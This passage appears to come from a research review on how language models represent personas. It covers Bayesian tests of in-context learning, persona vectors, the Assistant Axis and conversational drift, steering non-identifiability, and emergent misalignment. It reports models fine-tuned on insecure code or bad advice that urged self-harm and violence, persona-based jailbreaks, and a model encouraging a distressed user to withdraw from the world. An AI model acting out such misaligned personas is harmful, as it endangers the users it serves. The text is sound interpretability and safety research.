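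A simple Bayesian test would compare the persona making the judgement with the persona that wrote the text. To approximate this, G. measured the model's uncertainty in predicting each summary's tokens under the two personas. The difference predicted the judgements of personas close to the Assistant, such as the professor, but not those of distinctive personas, such as the pirate. Comparing a distinctive persona's uncertainty with the Assistant's on the same text predicted its judgements much better. G. also tried each of the other personas as the point of comparison, and the Assistant ranked in the top three of 23 candidates for seven of the eight most distinctive personas.

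Low uncertainty alone doesn't explain the judgements, because famous memorised passages were very predictable to the model and it still denied writing them. G. proposes, as a speculative explanation, that the model performs a Bayesian test in which the Assistant is the only alternative it can readily evaluate. A mixture in which the Assistant has most of the weight might behave similarly, but the evidence is correlational. When G. used a persona's distance from the Assistant to choose the right comparison for a judge left out of the fitting, the predicted judgements correlated at only 0.47 with the actual ones.

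### Is prediction from context Bayesian?

All of these interpretations assume that models update on a prompt in roughly the way Bayes' rule requires. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this on data whose order doesn't matter. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin tosses and gives heads a probability of 70%. It then generates 25 more tosses itself and predicts again. It has received no new information about the coin, so its new prediction, averaged over many repetitions, should still be 70%. Any Bayesian predictor for such data must have this property, called the martingale property.

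The models included Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT. Most passed the coin test when they generated 25 tosses, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures were more common with 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a text list of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In a related test, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 were shown more and more tosses of a coin, and their uncertainty about it shrank more slowly than a Bayesian predictor's would, so the examples again had less effect on the predictions than they should.

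Falck and colleagues note that small errors accumulate over a long continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step, the chance of at least one departure in 100 steps is 63%. They therefore focused on short continuations and looked for large violations.

Failing this test rules out a mixture whose components ignore order, but not every mixture, because a character telling a story should write different things at the end and at the beginning. In any exact decomposition of a model's output, however artificial, the posterior weights are a martingale, which means that while the model generates its own text, each weight may rise or fall, but its average over many continuations must stay the same. We could therefore test whether a persona coefficient is a posterior weight by checking whether it drifts on average as the model writes. Drift in long conversations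 is harder to interpret, because the user's messages also provide evidence.

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025), the main reply to Falck and colleagues, accepts that models are not exactly Bayesian and measures how far they deviate. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with ideal predictors. After 256 coin tosses, the average KL divergence from the ideal prediction was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter one. They traced the effect of order to positional encoding, the part of a transformer's input that marks each token's position. When they restarted the position numbers within each example, the variation between orderings fell by a factor of 21, but predictions became slightly worse.

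Positional encoding can't fully explain failed martingale tests in every setting. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) reports experiments with transformers that learn which of several options gives the highest reward. A modified architecture made their choices independent of the order of past results, but they still failed every martingale test.

We also can't tell from the small divergences whether a model represents a hidden coin. Chlon and colleagues found that when there were few examples, the models' predictions were much closer to Bayesian predictions than to raw frequencies, which give a symbol that hasn't appeared yet a probability of zero. But frequencies calculated after adding one to every count were about as close to the models' predictions as the Bayesian ones were. This is the urn rule again, which can be applied without representing a hidden coin.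 Average divergence is also a poor guide to rare components, because a component that accounts for one text in 26 billion could vanish without measurably changing the average.

Researchers have applied similar tests to the beliefs that models state in words. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's initial belief predicts which way its reasoning will shift that belief, and treats a predictable shift as a sign of entrenchment. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models the exact prior and likelihoods for eight fictional classes of protein and asked for the posterior after each of up to six experiments. Models that had to answer immediately made large errors, while those that could reason first came close to the exact answer when the problem had a simple solution. This shows that current models can apply Bayes' rule, but a model could do so in its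 written reasoning without weighing possible characters each time it predicts a word.

### What the choice of personas builds in

Some of the apparent structure comes from the experimental design. Bigelow and colleagues allowed only two hypotheses, the persona and everything else, and a yes/no answer always has a single log-odds value. If the examples led the model to voice a sarcastic teenager who gave the same answers as a psychopath, the experiment would count this as psychopathy. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the three coefficients must sum to one even if the speaker resembles none of the three personas. A low R² can indicate this mismatch. For psychopathy, R² was only 0.33 after 64 statements, so most of the activation's departure from the average lay outside the space of the three vectors.

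Bigelow and colleagues also ran their experiment on a task without a persona. The model had to classify sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, using examples that swapped the meanings of the three labels. The same equation predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for personas that the model already tended to express, such as interest in science. The S-shaped curve and the additive effect of steering are therefore not specific to characters, and could appear whenever a model learns an unfamiliar rule from examples.

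The design also barely tests whether a persona is stable across subjects. The final question always came from the same dataset as the examples, so a model could do well by learning to approve of callous statements and reject kind ones on this questionnaire alone. If the examples instead raised the weight of a psychopathic character, its traits should also appear when the user changes the subject, for example by asking for help with a condolence letter.

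## Directions for personas inside the network

Researchers can measure a model's activations while it writes about any subject, so these measurements might show whether a persona persists when the subject changes, which a questionnaire can't. They usually use a persona vector, a direction in activation space associated with one trait or role.

### Making a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the method step by step. It starts with a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A separate language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation). One prompt in each pair asks for the trait, and the other asks the model to avoid it. The model under study then answers questions with both kinds of prompt. Researchers record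 its activations at one layer, average them over the tokens of each response, and average again over all the responses of each kind. The persona vector is the difference:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it).

If sycophantic responses averaged (3, 1, 2) on three coordinates and the others averaged (1, 1, 2), the vector would be (2, 0, 0). Anything the two sets share, such as the subject of the questions, largely cancels out.

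Researchers steer the model by adding αv to its activations at every token, where α sets the strength. Lambert illustrates this with a vector for evil. At α = 0.5 the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Researchers also monitor the model by measuring how far its activations extend along v. This projection, measured at the last token of the prompt, predicts how strongly the response will express the trait.

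A difference of averages exists for almost any two sets of text, such as long and short ones or French and English ones, so finding a persona vector is not evidence of a character. Evidence has to come from how the vector behaves in new situations and how it relates to other vectors.

Lambert describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues, who made a vector for the high and low end of each of five standard personality traits. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The outgoing and solitary vectors had a cosine of −0.84, while vectors for different traits were nearly at right angles. For nine of the ten vectors, the measured trait changed almost linearly with steering strength. These vectors work like separate sliders. If the model were a mixture of whole characters, steering should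 instead change several traits together, such as a pirate's vocabulary and attitude to property. But each vector came from prompts about a single trait, which made separate sliders a more likely result.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports persona directions in OLMo-3 7B that were usable after 0.22% of pre-training. Because a base model doesn't reliably follow system prompts, the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue a story about what Alex would do. The vector for evil reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pre-training. Early vectors also steered the fully post-trained model. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training draws on personas learned earlier.

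The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, so about 9% of their squared length lay along the final direction. Either this small shared part produced the behaviour, or several different directions can produce it.

### Roles as points in a space

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 275 roles, such as consultant, teacher, ghost and leviathan, in the post-trained models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Another language model judged whether each of the 1,200 responses played the role fully, played it partially by still identifying as an AI, or did neither. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for full and partial responses separately, which gave 377 to 463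 role vectors per model.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Accounting for 70% of the variation among roles took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the components of this persona space accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

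The first component was much the same in all three models. In Llama, it ran from ghosts, hermits and bards at one end to interpreters, tutors and reviewers at the other. The roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between any two models. The models' default Assistant was within 3% of one end of the range, but much closer to the middle on the next nine components. The similarity between models fell quickly after the first component. The correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.89 on the second and 0.56 on the third. Gemma's second component was different, and its third had almost no relation to theirs.

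Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all fully played roles. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model.

This component is prominent partly because of the study's design. The analysis included both full and partial performances, so some vectors came from responses in which the model still called itself an AI and others from responses in which it had dropped that identity. This difference was likely to be one of the largest in the data.

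### Characters or coordinates?

It took 4 to 19 components to account for 70% of the variation among the 275 role vectors, which suggests that the models build most roles from a small set of shared qualities. If the roles had nothing in common, with vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, it would take 192 components.

A space with few dimensions can still contain separate characters, since the three distinct components in Yan and colleagues' small networks occupied only a plane. The characters are separate if individual texts gather at a few points rather than spread out between them, and principal component analysis gives the same kind of result in both cases.

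Each role vector is an average of up to 1,200 responses, so, like an average sycophancy score, it could come from either a mixture or a blend. Gaps between the vectors would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the roles. A better test would be to look for clusters among single responses to prompts that don't name a role.

Steering gives some evidence that only one end of the axis corresponds to a recognisable character, the Assistant. The other end is a direction away from that character, and what the model becomes depends on the prompt, the steering strength and the model. Lu and colleagues took 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked the models questions like "Who are you?" while steering them away from the Assistant. Qwen tended to invent a human life, and as an economist it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.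 Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, and Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones about equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives a clearer example of a direction that several characters share. The researchers fitted a direction to the Assistant's preferences between tasks, then steered with it while the model played six personas. On average, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 5% at one end of the steering range to about 95% at the other. On open-ended prompts, the same direction could make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. It seems to represent something like "what the current speaker favours", and its effect depends on who is speaking. If each character were a separate component with its own mechanisms, there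 would be no reason to expect a direction fitted to the Assistant to steer the others.

Lu and colleagues also looked for these dimensions in a base model. They ran the post-trained Gemma's responses through the base version and repeated the analysis. The first three dimensions had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the post-trained model, so post-training had changed little about how the network represents a given text. But because the base model was reading another model's responses, the comparison doesn't show how often it would produce these roles itself, which is what a component's prior weight measures.

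In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the Assistant and had them continue the phrase "My job is to". The steered models described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often, and religious callings less often. This suggests that the Assistant draws on human types that predate it, as the persona selection model proposes.

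### Drift during a conversation

Lu and colleagues tested whether the Assistant remains stable by simulating conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 in each of four domains, with other language models playing the users. The models stayed close to their usual position on the axis during coding and writing help, but moved well away from the Assistant in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models tested showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

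Movement along the axis is related to how the model behaves. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which acts only when the activations' projection on the axis falls below a threshold, adding just enough of the axis vector to bring it back to the threshold. The best settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona (jailbreaks are prompts meant to defeat safety training), without lowering the model's scores on tests of ability. In one simulated conversation, Llama without capping encouraged a distressed user to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

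A posterior weight should accumulate evidence over the conversation. Lu and colleagues converted each user message into a vector that summarised its meaning and used it to predict the next response's position on the axis. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous response. If each message added its evidence to a running total, we would expect it to predict the change better than the position.

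A model that reacted only to the latest message could produce these figures. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65% of the variation in position and nothing carries over from earlier turns. Suppose also that the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.55, since messages within a conversation resemble each other. The latest message would then account for about 10% of the change in position, as observed.

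The regression doesn't prove that earlier turns are irrelevant, though. A message about childhood trauma is a sign that the conversation is therapy-like, and therapy-like conversations are the ones that drift. The message could therefore predict the model's position even if the model had moved there gradually. A direct test would put the same final message after different histories and compare the responses.

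A jailbreak conversation with Qwen shows that the movement can be reversed. The opening message told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and its activations moved away from the Assistant. They moved back when the user asked for practical explanations, even though the opening instruction was still in the prompt. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but it refused a later request for help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. A posterior could move back like this if the model treated its own explanations as evidence for the Assistant. But the measurement averages activations over the response, so an explanation may look like the Assistant's work simply because the Assistant usually writes explanations.

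Distance from the Assistant is also a weak guide to harm. Lu and colleagues began conversations with Qwen using 275 roles and 10 harmless questions, and followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The first response's position on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful answers were rare after responses near the Assistant's end, but ranged from few to many after responses far from it. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Wolf and colleagues' theorems require an unwanted component that itself behaves badly, so the far end of the axis can't serve as that component.

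### The Assistant in 31 languages

Changing the language of a conversation can leave its subject and the requested role the same, so it is a useful test of whether a persona direction is stable. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted Qwen3-32B's Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and averaged 0.743.

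Sampling noise explains little of this. Two independent extractions had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If noise were the only difference, the English and Swahili axes would have a cosine of about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93. Translation is harder to rule out as a cause, since a language model translated all the prompts and no human checked the translations.

The axis was generally longer, and closer to the English axis, in languages with more text on the web. The model also played roles more fully in those languages. The judge rated 82% of role-play responses as complete in the high-resource languages and 38% in the low-resource ones. Yoo and colleagues used only complete performances for their axes, but those in low-resource languages may still have been less distinctive. Chinese was an exception, because it has plenty of text and had the longest axis of all, yet its axis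 had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one.

These differences affect measurement. When Yoo and colleagues applied a threshold calibrated in English, the model's default state was above it in English but below it in all 30 other languages. In those languages, a monitor using this threshold would report that the Assistant had drifted before the user asked for anything unusual.

The effect on steering was much smaller. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, along with a jailbreak that told it to play an amoral character. It gave useful help with these requests 51% of the time without steering, 23% with strong steering towards the Assistant and 58% with steering away. Steering away from the Assistant along each language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often on average than steering along the English axis, even though the directions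 differed substantially.

### The argument that steering vectors are not unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this kind of equivalence is unavoidable. Suppose we add αv to the activations at one layer. If α is small, the resulting change in the model's scores for possible next tokens is approximately αJv, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each score responds to each coordinate of the activation. Now suppose that the scores don't respond at all to some other vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

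J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

Adding v plus any multiple of v₀ therefore has the same effect as adding v. The vectors that J maps to zero form its null space. If the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, and no experiment on the model's output can distinguish them. For example, if the scores depended only on the first two of three coordinates, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 7) would be equivalent.

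The algebra is correct, but its consequences are limited because the equivalent vectors differ only in a component that J maps to zero. Only one of them has no such component. Researchers with access to the network can calculate J, so they could in principle find that vector.

The size of the null space is also unclear. The Jacobian J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate. Because the vocabulary is much larger than the number of coordinates, the null space may contain only the zero vector. J also changes with the prompt, so two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if their difference is in the null space for every prompt.

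Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space from activations on 200 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They counted the directions in which activations varied noticeably, found about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama and between 116 and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen, and treated the rest as null. But with one activation per prompt, activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so this method would classify at least 95% of Llama's activation space as null even if the network responded strongly to every direction. A direction in which activations seldom vary may still have a large effect when it is added to them. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the same as those with little effect.

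### What the equivalence tests measured

Their main experiment compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random vector at right angles to v. They studied five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, and used classifiers to score the outputs for 100 new prompts. They measured differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Two independent sets of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so these results are close to no difference.

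We should expect this result whether or not traits have unique directions. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given direction. Even if a single direction controlled politeness, adding a random vector with the same length as v would hardly change how polite the model was. The random vectors in this test also had a length of one, and the paper does not state the length of v. If v had a length of 10, adding one of them to v would turn it by less than six degrees.

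Another test added random vectors of the same length as v to v and measured the change in the scores for the next token. The addition moved the scores by 54% to 84% as much as v did in Llama, and by 85% to 105% as much in Qwen. The random vectors were therefore not in the null space, where adding them would have changed nothing. They had little effect on the measured traits but a large effect on the model's output.

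Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this change was smaller than the change from replacing v with a random vector. The ratio of the first to the second was between 0.47 and 0.73. But replacing v removes one vector and adds another, so it is a larger intervention than adding one. If the two vectors have equal length and are at right angles, the replacement covers √2 times the distance. The ratio would then be 1/√2, or about 0.71, if the network responded equally to every direction. Four of the five ratios for Qwen were between 0.71 and 0.73. Llama's were mostly lower, as we would expect if v had a stronger effect than a random vector.

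Venkatesh and Kurapath compared vectors computed in two ways, as the usual difference of averages and as the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, which is an angle of about 123 degrees. Their effects nevertheless differed by a d of only 0.19. They take this as evidence that very different vectors can have equivalent effects.

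A simpler explanation is that neither vector had much effect. If the vectors have equal length, the part of the second that points against the first should produce the reverse of the first's effect, at 54% of its size. For the two to match, the rest of the second vector would have to contribute 154% of the first's effect. A principal component also has no natural sign, so the method could equally have returned the opposite vector. If the effects are roughly linear, a vector and its opposite can both match the first only if all the effects are close to zero.

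To rule this out, we need to know how much each vector changed the trait compared with no steering. The paper shows the difference vector's effect only as curves, with no value of d. It gives neither curves nor d for the principal component, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the two vectors were equally effective or both ineffective.

In some conditions, the results did not meet the paper's own standard for equivalence. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 random directions for each trait, the average d was above 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test with different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those that had produced the vector. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but Cohen's d divides the gap between averages by the spread of the scores, so noisier scores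 would make d smaller for a given gap.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits in open models, already cites non-identifiability as a proven constraint on steering. The proof supports a modest version of this claim, which is that a vector that changes behaviour as intended need not be the model's own representation of the trait.

Braun (2026) provides better evidence for the modest version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* made steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well on average, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type tended to be easy to steer with the others. Here the vectors did have an effect of their own, because each type increased the target behaviour on average compared with no steering. So we can't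 count a model's personas by counting the directions researchers have found, since several directions may be versions of one persona.

### Personas with more than one direction

One response is to look for all the directions in the activations that reveal a persona, instead of only the best one. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) give a model maths problems with and without a persona instruction and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. They remove the direction the classifier used, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until the accuracy falls to chance. The removed directions together form the persona's subspace.

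In one layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct, each of six personas had between 18 and 23 directions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each had between 26 and 36. The personas included a frustrated assistant, one that refuses to answer and one that uses emoji. The emoji persona had as many directions as the refusing one in Llama and one more in Qwen, so the number seems to depend more on the model and the procedure than on how complex the persona is. The classifiers' inputs were activations averaged over the whole prompt, including the persona instruction, so some directions may only indicate that the instruction contained particular words.

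The subspaces still had a causal effect. Malik and ElSherief split each activation into a persona part and a remainder, and rescaled the persona part. In Llama, reversing the persona part significantly reduced five of the six personas, compared with three when they subtracted an ordinary difference vector.

To test refusal, the researchers used harmful requests and reversed the directions cumulatively, starting with the one they had found first. The model often answered requests involving fraud or cybercrime after only a few directions were reversed, while requests involving physical harm or harassment usually required more. If refusal were a single character that the model switched on or off, reversing the same few directions should have worked for every kind of request.

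The subspaces transferred unevenly to new tasks. Malik and ElSherief's range of control over emoji use fell by 77% when they moved from maths problems to general instructions. Their range for responding in Chinese fell by 15% on a different set of maths problems. Their range for refusal grew to 2.6 times its original size on harmful requests, although the original range was small.

After removing all these directions, Malik and ElSherief could still detect the personas with non-linear classifiers. The best of these identified whether the persona was present with 73% to 79% accuracy, while linear classifiers were close to chance. A list of directions can therefore capture everything a linear classifier can detect and still miss part of what the model represents.

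### Steering that moves answers the wrong way

Average effects can also hide how often steering fails. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tests vectors made from several types of prompt and reports results for individual questions. Vectors from every prompt type increased the target behaviour on average, but between 29% and 43% of individual answers moved in the opposite direction. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, about half did.

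This is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering changes a persona's prior weight, since changing the prior would almost never make the persona's own answer less likely. Bigelow and colleagues found that this idea fit their data well, but they studied other models and averaged over many prompts, and averaging could hide reversals on single questions.

Braun studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found two measurements that predict which ones can be steered reliably. One is how well the activations of matching and non-matching answers separate along the steering vector. The other is how closely the individual differences that are averaged to make the vector agree in direction. When they agree poorly, the vector can point well away from nearly all of them. For example, if a large number of differences of equal length have an average cosine of 0.04 with each other, each has a cosine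 of only about 0.2 with their average. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. On that account, how well a single direction represents a persona varies by trait.

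## Changing the weights: fine-tuning and pruning

Steering works only while someone keeps adding a vector, whereas fine-tuning and pruning change the network itself. Both offer another way to test whether a model consists of separable characters. If it does, fine-tuning the model on one of a character's behaviors should also make that character's other behaviors more common, and pruning the right weights should leave a network with only one character.

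### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known result of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told some users to give themselves electric shocks, recommended violence to people who wanted money fast and called for humanity to be wiped out.

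How often emergent misalignment occurs depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 preregistered questions. An answer counts as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that Betley and colleagues also ran. Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as educational material produced the effect.

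Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what sort of person would write such code. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's program is more likely than average to be malicious, so each example is evidence that the Assistant is malicious.

Critics object that the same theory could have explained the opposite result. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so a model that stayed friendly would also have seemed to infer character correctly. The theory's prediction depends on which kinds of programmer we consider. Suppose that one programmer in a thousand is malicious and always leaves a vulnerability, while the others do so one time in five. After five vulnerable programs in a row, the programmer is about three times as likely to be malicious as not. But an incompetent programmer might also leave a vulnerability every time. No amount of such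 code could then distinguish incompetence from malice, and the prediction would depend on the prior probability of each, which nobody has measured.

The 20% is also hard to interpret as a posterior weight. If each example were only 1% more probable under one character than under another, 6,000 examples would change their odds by a factor of about e⁶⁰, leaving one with almost no weight. The model could still give a mix of malicious and harmless answers if several characters fit the code equally well, if the favored character is malicious only some of the time, or if training moved the model only part of the way toward that character.

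### Features that resemble characters

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect isn't specific to code. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset produced more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice was slightly worse than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which is too little information to specify a character in detail, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had. The retrained model sometimes referred to itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

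To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Each direction, or feature, ideally has a recognisable meaning. Wang and colleagues picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen after the harmful training, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that induced the most misalignment.

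The strongest of the ten features is active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

The search selected features for their effect on misalignment, so we should expect them to have that effect. The other text that activates them is more informative, and it supports the view that harmful training draws on existing characters. The support is uneven, though, because the ten features also include some for understatement and first-person narration, styles that many characters share.

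Work on open models has produced similar evidence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation in four models, and weakened features for the Assistant's identity. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

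Two other results from Wang and colleagues fit a simple mixture less well. When they varied the share of bad examples in the training data, misalignment appeared only when bad examples made up at least 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. A mixture whose weights followed that share would misbehave roughly in proportion to it. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, before the tests detected any change in behaviour.

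They also reversed the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.1%. This doesn't necessarily mean the model switched back to a stored Assistant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that in its own experiments, what looked like almost immediate recovery was largely due to differences in the length of the training responses. After the researchers corrected for length, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

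### One direction or several

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked whether different harmful datasets change a model in the same way. They computed a misalignment direction for each retrained model from differences in its average activations. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities above 0.8, and removing one model's direction from other models also reduced their misalignment. We would expect this if every dataset strengthened the same character.

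Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, extended the comparison to attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. For each copy, they transplanted 368 retrained heads one at a time into the original model and ranked them by how far they moved its activations towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies. Three random selections of five heads would have even one head in common less than once in a thousand times. Restoring the original versions of the top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 51% to 13% in the finance model, from 42% to 11% in the sports model and from 39% to 23% in the medical model. Restoring random heads from the same layers had much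 less effect.

All three of these datasets consist of bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement when it included other formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the direction from medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction from financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction from insecure code. In the model fine-tuned on medical advice, removing its own direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

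As the steering experiments showed, several directions can have the same effect on behaviour, so a low cosine similarity doesn't prove there are two characters. The increase to 15.3% is harder to explain, because removing one representation of a malicious character shouldn't make another stronger. The evidence therefore favours a mechanism shared by models trained on bad advice, but not a single character behind every case of emergent misalignment.

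Nadaf looked for the relevant structure before any harmful training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small subspace for each of four subjects, and these subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout harmful training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the original subspace to the model without harmful training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

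This is good evidence that the structure existed before fine-tuning and can cause misalignment. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning spreads misbehaviour through this structure, because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it had nothing to generalise.

The training method also matters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions it can use. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-32B, broad misalignment was highest at rank 1 and fell almost to zero by rank 64. One interpretation is that a rank-1 correction is too small to represent the specific skill of writing insecure code, so training uses an existing misaligned persona instead. The result fits the idea that such a persona exists,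 but it is a problem for the view that fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating, because the same examples carry the same evidence about their author at any rank.

### Does the whole character rise?

We can derive what should happen if training adds a single new character. Suppose that a fraction w of the model's replies now come from that character and the rest from the old Assistant. If the Assistant shows some bad behaviour at rate r and the new character shows it at rate c, the new overall rate is r + w(c − r). Domingues and colleagues measure each increase as a share of the room left above the old rate. In this example their measure is

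Δ = w(c − r) / (1 − r).

If the new character always misbehaves, c is 1 and every behaviour rises by w. If it misbehaves only in some ways, the increases differ, but the ratios between them stay the same however strong the training is.

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models separately on each of 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviours. Averaged over the datasets, deception in Gemma-4-31B rose by 0.425, while no other behaviour rose by more than 0.066. Ministral-3-14B changed in nearly every respect. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because LoRA left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Among pairs of retrained models with identical scores on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

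These results rule out a single harmful character that explains every case, but not a combination of several characters. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. No retrained model matched the profile of any single feature. With enough characters we could reproduce any profile, so an explanation based on several characters is useful only if we can identify them independently and predict the profile from them.

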